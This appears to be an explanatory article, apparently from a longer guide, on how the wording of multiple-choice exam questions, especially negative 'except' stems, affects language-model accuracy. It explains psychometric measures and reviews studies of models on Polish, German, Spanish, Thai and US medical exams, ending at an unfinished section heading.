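# How the wording of exam questions affects the accuracy of language models

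## Parts of an exam question and the measures of how hard it is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. Researchers judge such models partly by giving them exams, usually multiple-choice questions from school subjects, university courses or professional licensing tests. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and people read it as a measure of knowledge. But an examiner can word the same question in many ways. If a model loses points when an examiner rewords a question without changing what it tests, part of the score reflects the wording. Testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something the test's makers did not intend to measure.

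Most of the tools used in research on wording come from educational testing, where examiners have long measured how hard a question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones.

### One item in two forms

An item is one exam question together with its answer options and scoring key. Here is an invented one:

> A 70-year-old woman with heart failure and type 2 diabetes takes the four drugs listed below. Which of them is most likely to raise the potassium level in her blood?
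>
> A. Furosemide
> B. Hydrochlorothiazide
> C. Insulin
> D. Spironolactone

The stem is everything before the options. In medical exams it often has two parts. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), the manual of the US National Board of Medical Examiners, calls them the vignette (here the sentence about the patient) and the lead-in (the question itself). The key, or correct option, is D, because spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium. The other options are distractors. Furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide make the kidneys excrete potassium, and insulin moves it from the blood into the cells.

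An examiner could keep the vignette, the options and the key, and replace the lead-in:

> Each of them tends to lower the potassium level in her blood EXCEPT:

This is now a negative question, one that asks for the exception or the false statement. The word "except" and the number of words in the stem are both surface features, because anyone can identify them without knowing any pharmacology.

Both forms use the same facts about the same four drugs, but a student may reach the answer differently in each. Billings and colleagues advise item writers to check that a knowledgeable examinee could usually guess the answer with the options covered. The positive form comes close to passing this check, since a heart-failure drug that raises potassium suggests spironolactone or a closely related drug. The "except" form fails because many drugs do not lower potassium. Whether the two forms are equally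 difficult depends on what "equally difficult" means, which the next section discusses.

### How a model takes the exam

The evaluator first combines the item's stem and lettered options into a single prompt, perhaps with an instruction or a few solved examples. The next step depends on whether the model has to write anything.

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The evaluator can look up the probabilities of the letters A to D directly after the prompt and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. If the probabilities for the potassium item are 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, the model's answer is D, which is correct, so the item scores 1.

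The evaluator can also score the full text of each option in place of its letter. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, sets out the calculation, which adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log-likelihood of an option = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + ...

Every extra token adds another negative log-probability to an option's score, so long options tend to score lower. Suppose "Insulin" is one token with probability 0.05 and "Spironolactone" is five tokens with probability 0.5 each. The sums are −3.00 and −3.47, so insulin scores higher. Per token, the values are −3.00 and −0.69, so spironolactone scores higher. Evaluators therefore often divide the sum by the option's length. Scoring the letter instead of the full text, or using a raw instead of a normalised sum, can change which option counts as the model's answer without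 any change to the model.

The other approach is to have the model write its answer and a program find the letter in the text. Evaluators have to do this when a company does not release token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* gives this reason for using the method on closed models. Written answers also suit reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Both methods are in current use, sometimes in the same evaluation. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) compares option probabilities when the model answers without thinking, and reads the letter from a final "Answer: X" line when it thinks first.

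According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators normally mark a written answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so a model can lose the point for the potassium item even if it can correctly explain what spironolactone does. The order of the options can also affect the result. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can shuffle the options and update the correct letter to match, according to the *Solvers* page of its documentation. Models usually write by drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may answer D on one run and C on the next.

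### The margin of error

An accuracy of 80% describes one particular set of items. Another set on the same subject would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions, and asks how far the accuracy on the sample is likely to lie from the accuracy on the pool. When every item scores 0 or 1, the standard error is

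SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. The accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a procedure that should capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions.

If a model answers 80% of 100 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04 and the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.0126 and the margin to 2.5 points, for an interval of 77.5% to 82.5%. Ten times as many items shrink the margin only by a factor of about three, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

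This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples, so with few items the interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated exams with a known true accuracy and found that at 100 items the nominal 95% interval contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes, giving a model with 20 right answers out of 20 a margin of zero. The paper recommends, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which stays within 0 and 100% and is centred closer to 50% than the observed accuracy. For 80 out of 100 it runs from 71.1% to 86.7%, but for 800 out of 1,000 it barely differs from the interval this formula gives.

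Evaluators can reduce the error that comes from chance in the model's answers by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

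Studies of wording usually compare two scores, which changes how the margin of error is calculated. Suppose a model answers 100 items in positive form and gets 80 right, then answers the same items in "except" form and gets 74 right. If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated exams, the six-point gap has a margin of error of 11.6 points. Because the items are the same, the evaluator can instead take the difference item by item, which Miller recommends wherever possible. If ten items went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the margin drops to 7.3 points, which is still wider than the gap. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the margin would be 2.3 points, small enough to distinguish the gap clearly from noise.

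Ten versions of each of 100 items produce 1,000 answers, but they don't reduce the margin of error as much as 1,000 separate items would, because answers about the same four drugs tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, the margin would be the same as for 100 items.

### Difficulty and discrimination indices

Suppose 200 medical students take the positive form of the potassium item and 160 answer correctly. Its difficulty index is the share who answered correctly, 160/200 = 0.80. The name can mislead, because **a high difficulty index means an easy item**. The index ranges from 0, when no student answers correctly, to 1, when every student does. Test developers also write the index as p and call it the "p-value", but it is unrelated to the p-value of a significance test.

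If another 200 students of the same standard take the "except" form and 148 answer correctly, its index is 0.74, so this form is the harder of the two. The index depends on both the item and the group of examinees. For practising cardiologists, both forms would have an index close to 1. Billings and colleagues regard items with an index above 0.95 or below 0.30 as giving little information about the group.

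The discrimination index measures how well an item separates strong examinees from weak ones. A simple version compares students with high and low marks on the whole exam. If 48 of the top 50 students get the potassium item right (96%) and 29 of the bottom 50 do (58%), the index is 0.96 − 0.58 = 0.38. Published studies more often report the point-biserial correlation, which Kaewboonlert, Poontananggul and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models*, describe as the most widely used measure. It uses every student's total score:

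r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ and M₀ are the mean exam scores of the students who got the item right and wrong, s is the standard deviation of all scores, and p is the difficulty index. With means of 72 and 63 and a standard deviation of 12, r = 9/12 × 0.4 = 0.30. r can range from −1 to 1. A negative value means that weaker students did better on the item than stronger ones, often because the examiner marked the wrong option as the key or because two options are defensible.

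### Odds ratios and logistic regression

Most studies of wording report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Hrabač and Trkulja (2019), in *What are the odds you will read this article?*, use a die: the probability of a six is 1/6, and the odds are 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 0.20. For the two groups of students:

| Form of the item | Right | Wrong | Difficulty index | Odds of a right answer |
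|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| "Except" | 148 | 52 | 0.74 | 2.85 |

The odds ratio for "except" is 2.85/4.00 = 0.71. A value below 1 means a right answer is less likely when the feature is present, and a value of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval, 0.45 to 1.14, includes 1, so 400 students are too few to rule out that "except" makes no difference.

In the table, an odds ratio of 0.71 corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 80% to 74%, not to 29% fewer right answers. The same ratio would lower accuracy from 50% to about 42%, or from 95% to 93%. If a model already answers nearly everything correctly, even an odds ratio far below 1 may lower its accuracy by only a few points.

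Logistic regression extends the calculation to several features at once. It models the natural logarithm of the odds as a sum, with one term for each feature. With "except" as the only feature, coded 1 when present and 0 when absent, the students' results give

ln(odds) = 1.386 − 0.340 × except

For the positive form, the odds are e^1.386 = 4.00. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, which here is e^−0.340 = 0.71.

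The method is useful when features tend to occur together. If "except" items also tend to be longer, a plain comparison counts any harm from length as an effect of "except". A regression with both features estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant, though it can adjust only for features that have been measured. Sidebotham and Jones (2026) illustrate the adjustment with simulated patients in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*. Kidney disease has an odds ratio for death of 2.03 on its own and 1.42 when the model also includes age and two other factors. The ratio falls largely because the older patients more often had kidney disease.

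The size of an odds ratio also depends on the unit. A coefficient of −0.01 per word gives an odds ratio of 0.99, which looks negligible, but fifty extra words would multiply the odds by 0.61. The difficulty index has the opposite problem because one unit covers its whole range, from an item nobody answers correctly to one everybody does. A coefficient of 3 therefore gives an odds ratio of 20, although a realistic step of 0.1 multiplies the odds by only 1.35.

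### Item response theory

The difficulty index cannot tell a hard item from a weak class. Item response theory addresses this by giving the examinee and the item separate numbers. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the examinee's ability. Its scale is set by convention, commonly with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "ability" can be any trait that a set of questions measures; *Understanding Vietnamese chicken farmers' knowledge and practices related to antimicrobial resistance* uses the same scale for what farmers know about drug resistance. The item's difficulty, b, is the point on this scale at which an examinee has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A higher b means a harder item, unlike the difficulty index, which is higher for easier items. The item's discrimination, a,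 determines how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around b.

Suppose the positive form of the potassium item has a = 1.5 and b = −1.2. An average student, with θ = 0, has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5 × 1.2)) = 1/(1 + 0.165) = 0.86 of answering correctly. The probability is 0.50 for a student at θ = −1.2 and 0.23 for one at θ = −2. If a were only 0.5, the average student's probability would be 0.65 and that of the student at θ = −2 would be 0.40, so a right answer would be much weaker evidence of a student's ability. If "except" raises b to −0.9 and leaves a at 1.5, the average student's probability falls from 0.86 to 0.79.

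One thing the formula leaves out is guessing. It lets the probability sink towards zero for very weak examinees, although anyone who picks blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version, which *Psychometric evaluation of a national exam for clinical undergraduates* applies to a medical exam, adds a floor c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c = 0.25, the student at θ = −2 has a 0.42 chance of answering correctly instead of 0.23. The parameter b is then the ability at which a student's chance is 0.625.

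Statisticians cannot observe θ, a or b directly, so they estimate them from a large table of right and wrong answers. They assume that all the items measure a single ability and that, for a given ability, success on one item does not affect success on another. The examinees can be language models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 models, separately for each benchmark. A b estimated from models may differ from one estimated from medical students. If two groups of equal ability have different chances of success on an item, the item shows differential item functioning, which a later section covers.

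## When a change of wording leaves the difficulty the same

Students did worse on the "except" form of the potassium item than on the positive form, although the two forms seem to require the same knowledge. Anyone who claims that wording changed a model's score "at the same difficulty" therefore has to specify whether they are judging difficulty by students' results or by what a student has to know.

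### Three meanings of difficulty

Human difficulty is the share of people who get an item wrong, or 1 minus the difficulty index. It is 0.20 for the positive form and 0.26 for the "except" form. Model difficulty is the share of language models that get the item wrong. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Take Out Your Calculators* that both figures depend on who takes the exam.

Demand is the knowledge and reasoning that an item requires, whoever takes the exam. Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák make a similar distinction for teaching software in *Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, using "complexity" for the intrinsic property and "difficulty" for how students perform. A complexity measure, such as the number of concepts a student needs, uses only the item's text and solution, while a difficulty measure uses only students' answers. But their complexity measures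 also include text length, which is a surface feature, so a researcher who calculates demand with such a measure may count wording as part of it. To study wording, the researcher needs a judgement of what an examinee must know and work out, which usually takes an expert in the subject.

Model difficulty can't be the standard for whether a rewording leaves a question equally hard, because it is the models' failure rate, and any wording that lowers their accuracy raises it by definition. If 20 of 25 models solve the positive form of a question and 15 solve the "except" form, model difficulty rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Item response theory has the same problem, because if a statistician treats the two forms as separate items and estimates the difficulty parameter b from the models' answers, the "except" form gets a higher b, which expresses the same fall in accuracy on another scale.

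Researchers can use human difficulty as a standard to test whether a wording lowers models' accuracy more than people's. But wording also affects how often people fail. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) reports a few exam questions that fewer than 40% of students answered correctly, and suggests that these may be misleading or trick questions. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1981 study of reading tests in which surface features of the passages, stems and options accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the difficulty index. If a researcher compares "except" items only with positive items that people fail equally often, the comparison won't show any loss of accuracy that people and models share.

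That leaves demand as the sense in which a rewording can keep the difficulty the same and still lower accuracy.

### Construct-irrelevant variance

Examiners of human students faced this problem long before language models existed. A test's construct is the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways scores can misrepresent the construct. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of it, or too broad, so that scores also vary for reasons unrelated to it. This construct-irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores.

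Messick's example of a score that is too low comes from a knowledge test with undue reading demands, on which poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Scores are too high when the format contains clues to the answer, or when some examinees already know the material, such as a passage in a reading test. On the same exam, a language model may lose points because of the word "except" and gain others because the exam was in its training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model has seen the questions in training.

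Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Reading demands distort a score interpreted as subject knowledge, but they are relevant if the score is meant to predict success in a job that involves reading. Messick calls deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" described in the US standards for mathematics teaching. What counts as irrelevant therefore depends on how the examiner defines the construct, and for language models the definition is often unsettled. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmarks define what they measure, but that nearly half of these definitions are contested.

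### The argument for a wording effect

The argument that wording lowered a model's score has three premises:

1. The two versions of the item demand the same knowledge and reasoning.
2. The model's accuracy on them differs by more than chance would produce.
3. The cause of the difference is not something the test should measure.

If all three are true, the gap is construct-irrelevant variance. Each is open to objection.

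Whether two wordings are equally difficult is a matter of judgement, and even careful researchers can get it wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote families of elementary tasks, each with an original prompt and three variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, and were meant to keep the same logic and difficulty. The researchers discarded 115 of 251 families after an audit for ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems and variants that had changed the task. In one spatial-reasoning family that passed the audit, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, and failed the other three prompts 11 times in total. The variant may contain an extra step that the researchers overlooked, or the models may share a weakness that people don't have. We can't tell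 which from the human results, because the human testers worked only on the original prompts.

Using a language model to judge whether two versions are equally hard is also risky. Wang and colleagues had models rate questions from a US college-admission test as easy, medium or hard. All the models did poorly at identifying the hard questions, and GPT-5.4, the newest model, tended to underestimate difficulty.

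Ruling out chance requires more than one answer to each version of a question. Among the twelve best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 61% to 85% of the prompt families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts. But about half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from prompts that they sometimes answered correctly and sometimes didn't, so an evaluator who asked each version once would mistake some of these lapses for effects of wording. The percentages also don't carry over to ordinary rewording of exam questions, because the researchers kept only variants that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, and 58% of the prompts included an image.

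Even when two versions of a question are equally demanding, a real gap in accuracy between them may come from something the examiner wants to test. A doctor who overlooks "not" in a drug warning can harm a patient, so a medical exam might reasonably penalise careless reading. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model missed the detail that the researchers had changed because it solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is a failure on a test of reliability, but on a test of pharmacology it would make the score a worse measure of what the model knows about drugs. By Messick's standard, an examiner who wants to count such mistakes must give evidence and arguments that careful reading belongs to the construct.

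### "Except" items, case histories and rare terms

The potassium pair meets the premise of equal demand better than most pairs would. A student who knows that spironolactone raises potassium can answer both forms, and so can a student who knows that the other three drugs lower it. This works because the examiner also replaced "raise" with "lower". Simply asking which drug does not raise potassium would have left three correct answers. To keep asking about drugs that raise potassium, the examiner would need different options:

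> Each of the following tends to raise the potassium level in the blood EXCEPT:
>
> A. Amlodipine
> B. Lisinopril
> C. Spironolactone
> D. Trimethoprim

The correct answer is A, because amlodipine has no notable effect on potassium. The original question had one drug that raises potassium, and this one has three. A student who knows only about spironolactone would get the original right, but could rule out only one option here and would have to guess among the other three.

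Textbooks list what drugs do far more often than what they don't do, so examinees often have to find an exception by elimination. Suppose a student recognises each drug that raises potassium with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, and has no opinion about drugs that don't. In the positive item, the student finds the one correct drug 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so the chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. In the "except" item, the student rules out every drug they recognise and guesses among the rest. The probabilities of recognising three, two, one or none are 0.512, 0.384, 0.096 and 0.008, which gives

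0.512 + 0.384/2 + 0.096/3 + 0.008/4 = 0.74

Accuracy falls by 11 percentage points even though the student reads every word correctly. For an examinee who recognises 95% of such drugs, it falls from 96% to 93%.

Another student might know all four drugs but overlook "except" and choose lisinopril. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which mistake the student made, because every wrong option in an "except" item is a true statement. An evaluator can ask the model about each drug separately. If it classifies all four correctly but still fails the "except" item, the failure probably isn't due to missing knowledge of these drugs. Bean and colleagues recommend separate tests of this kind for skills that a benchmark requires but doesn't intend to measure. Real exams rarely contain matched pairs, so lower accuracy on their negative questions could have either cause.

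Long case histories raise a similar problem. The potassium item mentions the woman's age, heart failure and diabetes, but spironolactone would still be the correct answer without any of these details. If the item instead asked whether she should start taking spironolactone, a sentence about failing kidneys would be essential, because poor kidney function makes a dangerous rise in potassium more likely. A sentence's length doesn't show whether it is padding, but an examiner can check by deleting it and asking an expert whether the best answer is still the same. An exam in clinical reasoning may include irrelevant details on purpose, because doctors have to find the relevant facts in crowded records. In a test of drug knowledge, such details only add reading.

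Replacing a rare term can change what an item tests. An examiner testing the effects of drugs can replace "hyperkalaemia" with "a high potassium level" without changing the demand, but one testing medical vocabulary would remove the knowledge being tested. Some explanations also give away the answer, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. For example, describing option D as "spironolactone, a potassium-sparing diuretic" helps a reader who doesn't know the name, but it also points to D as the correct answer.

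### Human difficulty and the errors of recent models

Experts can compare the demands of a few dozen pairs of questions, but most exam questions have no reworded version. Researchers who work with existing exams therefore often use how hard people find a question as a substitute for its demands. Studies of recent models show how closely the models' errors match this human difficulty.

Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, gave five models 240 questions from the Polish specialist exam in anaesthesiology and intensive care. They ran the tests between December 2025 and February 2026, with models that included ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. For each item, the researchers compared the difficulty index among the doctors who had taken the exam with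 the share of models that answered correctly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.36 for the autumn 2024 exam and 0.35 for the spring 2025 exam. They also divided the items at a difficulty index of 0.5:

| Difficulty index among doctors | Items | Right answers by models | Wrong answers by models | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
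| Below 0.5 | 41 | 136 | 69 | 66.3% |
| 0.5 or higher | 199 | 870 | 125 | 87.4% |

Models did worse on the items where doctors did worse. Their odds of a right answer were 3.53 times as high for the easier items as for the harder ones (95% confidence interval 2.50 to 4.99). They still answered two-thirds of the harder items correctly, and 125 of their 194 errors (64%) were on items that at least half of the doctors had answered correctly.

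The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the five models' answers to the same item as independent. Wojtas and colleagues call the association exploratory for this reason, and they could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. The correlations may also understate the relationship, because with five models an item's share of correct answers can take only six values, which leaves many items tied.

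Results on the German M2 exam, which medical students take before their final practical year, follow a similar pattern. In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, Kirchberger (2026) tested GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 316 items of the autumn 2024 exam, including those with images. Each model answered 289 correctly, or 91.5%. The study platform AMBOSS rates each item from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest) based on its users' results. From level 1 to level 5, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 78.1% for GPT-5 Instant and from 98.9% to 81.3% for Gemini. Each additional level multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.52 for GPT-5 Instant and 0.58 for Gemini. Even so, only 7 of GPT-5 Instant's 27 errors and 6 of Gemini's 27 were on the 32 level 5 items.

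The two models missed 16 of the same items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been about two (27 × 27/316 = 2.3), so something about these items made them hard for both models. But each model also missed 11 items that the other got right, which a single difficulty rating per item can't explain. Kirchberger attributes the shared errors mainly to multistep cases and "negative-selection questions", not to missing medical knowledge. This is weak evidence for a wording effect, because Kirchberger doesn't say how many of the 16 items were negative questions and describes a qualitative analysis of the shared errors as the most critical next step.

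On the US medical licensing exam, the relationship is weaker still. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 21 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025), to estimate the difficulty of 667 items. The rank correlation with human difficulty was only 0.13, compared with 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college-admission test. Of the third of medical items that people found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. The correlation is low partly because most models answered most of the medical items correctly, which leaves little variation to explain. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) found similarly high accuracy on the Japanese medical exam, where GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95%. Harder questions reduced these models' accuracy much less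 than they had reduced that of earlier models.

Newer models can also solve questions that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, model accuracy generally rose with the number of correct human judgements, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human judgements were wrong. Across 19 types of task that Kelly and colleagues designed to make models fail, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to do better on the types where people did worse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled to count objects in pictures.

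These correlations don't show what makes an item hard. Doctors may fail an item because it tests an obscure fact or because they overlook a "not", and either cause could produce a difficulty index of 0.40. Models might also fail it for either reason. The Polish and German studies did not test a second wording of any item, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

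## Negative questions in real exams

Real exams rarely ask the same question in both positive and negative form, so researchers have to compare an exam's negative questions with its other questions, which test different facts. This weakness affects studies of both students and language models.

### Why examiners avoid negative stems

Guides for exam writers advise against negative questions, and the rules of the Korean Medical Licensing Examination prohibit them. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) say in *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* that the rules ban these questions because they add unnecessary mental work and lead to more wrong answers. In the drafting process they describe, software rejects any question stem that contains "not", "except" or "least".

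Rush, Rankin and White (2016) argue in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* that an item tests a learning objective better when students have to identify a correct answer rather than an incorrect one. They also warn about double negatives. If the stem asks which statement is not true and an option reads "Insulin does not raise the potassium level", the student has to work through two negations to rule it out.

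Examiners keep writing negative questions partly because they are easier to write, as Rush and colleagues note. A negative question needs only one plausible false option, where a positive question needs several, and the examiner can take the true statements from a textbook. In a year of exams for third-year veterinary students at Kansas State University, 198 of 1,682 multiple-choice items (11.8%) had a negative stem.

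The guides do allow exceptions. Doctors and vets have to know which treatments would harm a patient, so Rush and colleagues accept questions about contraindicated treatments, as long as the examiner makes the word "contraindicated" stand out and phrases every option positively. One of their own examples of a simple recall question asks which species does not have a gall bladder. Students learn this absence as a fact, so they can answer directly instead of ruling out the other options.

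A ban on negative stems also changes what examiners ask. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing "Which of the following is NOT an appropriate next step?" with "What is the best next step?" The two questions can't share a set of options, because the first needs several appropriate steps and the second only a single best one. As with the potassium item, the replacement tests somewhat different knowledge.

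Negative questions often have other faults. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* includes a "true except" item whose options mix complications, signs and treatments of a disease. One option is much longer than the rest, and another contains "all", which experienced examinees take as a sign that a statement is false. These clues could make the item easier even if "except" makes it harder.

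Many negative questions ask which of several statements is false. Rush and colleagues count this format as a flaw even when the question asks for the true statement, because students have to judge four or five statements for a single mark. In their data, questions in this format were more likely to be difficult and to separate strong students from weak ones. If negative questions are hard, the cause may therefore be the format rather than the negation.

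### Negative questions in the Spanish residency exam

Medical graduates in Spain take a national exam that ranks them for specialist training. Murias Quintana, Rodríguez Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the ability to discriminate medical multiple-choice questions*, analysed 2,890 questions from the 2009 to 2021 exams, which an average of about 11,000 candidates took each year. They sorted the questions into four types and classed 445 as negative.

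Their difficulty index corrects for guessing by deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer, as the exam does. If a share p of candidates answers correctly and nobody leaves the question blank, the index is p − (1 − p)/3. It is 0 when everyone guesses blindly among four options and 1 when everyone is right.

| Type of question | Items | Mean corrected difficulty index | Mean point-biserial correlation | Median characters in stem |
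|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case history without image | 1,326 | 0.576 | 0.307 | 390 |
| Case history with image | 393 | 0.528 | 0.261 | 309 |
| Short direct question | 726 | 0.526 | 0.296 | 106 |
| Negative question | 445 | 0.510 | 0.289 | 104 |

The negative questions have the lowest mean index, and Murias Quintana and colleagues call them the most challenging type. But most of the gap is between them and the case histories without images, which have stems almost four times as long and often test different skills. The short direct questions are a better comparison because their stems and options are about as long as the negative questions'.

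Converted back to the share of right answers, the means are about 63.3% for negative questions and 64.4% for direct ones. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from negative questions being 3.8 points harder to their being 1.5 points easier. Negative questions also separated strong candidates from weak ones slightly less well, but that difference, too, is small enough to be chance.

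So the negative questions in this exam were at most a little harder than comparable positive ones. This doesn't establish how much harder "not" makes a given question, because the examiners chose which facts to ask about negatively. If they chose easier facts, the comparison would underestimate the added difficulty. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving the two forms of each question to different, randomly chosen groups of candidates.

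### Four chatbots on a Thai medical exam

Kaewboonlert and colleagues tested four chatbots on questions modelled on the first part of Thailand's medical licensing exam. They started with 300 questions that third-year medical students had answered voluntarily in 2021 and 2022, then removed 12 with pictures and 6 that were not in English. Of the remaining 282 questions, 24 were negative and 150 contained a case history. The questions averaged 49 words. The students found the exam hard, with a mean difficulty index of 0.35.

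Between 18 and 24 January 2024, the researchers entered each question in a separate session, with the instruction to choose the best answer. GPT-4 answered 89.0% correctly, Microsoft Bing 83.7%, GPT-3.5 67.0% and Google Bard 63.8%. The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each chatbot, using five features of the questions as predictors. The table gives the odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. Bold type marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

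| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bing | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, per word | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | 1.00 (0.98–1.02) | 1.00 (0.98–1.02) | **0.98 (0.97–1.00)** |
| Negative wording | 0.55 (0.22–1.35) | 0.44 (0.15–1.30) | 0.46 (0.18–1.22) | **0.26 (0.10–0.69)** |
| Case history | 0.94 (0.50–1.77) | 1.57 (0.63–3.93) | 0.94 (0.43–2.04) | 0.56 (0.30–1.07) |
| Difficulty index | **28.03 (4.68–167.98)** | **90.13 (4.30–1,887.54)** | **18.9 (1.84–195.42)** | **18.73 (3.12–112.45)** |
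| Discrimination index | 2.80 (0.34–23.32) | 4.85 (0.20–116.54) | 9.66 (0.67–140.06) | **9.31 (1.02–84.68)** |

All four odds ratios for negative wording are below 1, but only Bard's is statistically significant (p = 0.007). The p-values for the other three chatbots are between 0.12 and 0.19. Kaewboonlert and colleagues accurately report no significant correlation for these three, but readers could easily mistake this for a finding that negative wording made no difference.

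GPT-4 had an odds ratio of 0.44. An accuracy of 89% corresponds to odds of 0.89/0.11 = 8.09. Multiplying by 0.44 gives odds of 3.56, or an accuracy of 3.56/4.56 = 78%. If the estimated odds ratio were exact, negative wording would have lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The same calculation gives drops from 84% to 70% for Bing, from 67% to 53% for GPT-3.5, and from 64% to 31% for Bard.

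The ends of GPT-4's confidence interval, 0.15 and 1.30, correspond to accuracies of 55% and 91%, so the data are compatible with a large loss, no loss or a small gain. A finding of no effect would need a narrow interval around 1, and this one is wide because there were only 24 negative questions. GPT-4 would have missed two or three of them if they had been no harder than the rest, and about five at 78% accuracy. The researchers would have needed roughly 150 negative questions for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 89% to 78%.

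The agreement among the four chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 24 questions. If a few of these happened to cover obscure facts, all four odds ratios would fall. The results also don't show that Bard was more sensitive to negative wording than the others, since its interval overlaps with each of theirs.

The regression controls for the difficulty index, so if negative wording lowers the accuracy of both students and chatbots, the odds ratios leave out some of that shared loss. The total loss from negative wording could therefore be larger than the odds ratios indicate.

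Another problem is that the researchers classified a question as negative if it contained "not", "no", "exclude" or "neither". A question about a patient with "no history of fever" would count as negative even if it asked for a correct answer, while an "except" question without any of the four words would be put in the comparison group. If negative wording does lower accuracy, both kinds of mistake would make the effect look smaller.

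The largest number in the table, GPT-4's odds ratio of 90 for the difficulty index, is for a difference of 1, the index's whole range. For a difference of 0.1, the odds ratio is about 1.6 for GPT-4 (90.13^0.1), 1.4 for GPT-3.5, and 1.3 for Bing and Bard. Kaewboonlert and colleagues describe the association as strongest for GPT-4, but GPT-4's interval is wide enough to include the estimates for the other three.

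Bard's odds ratio of 9.31 for the discrimination index is likewise only about 1.25 for a difference of 0.1 in the index, and it is barely statistically significant. Bard's odds of a right answer fell by about 2% with each extra word in the question (odds ratio 0.98), although the paper's text describes the result as if longer questions had been easier.

### The Chinese licensing exam

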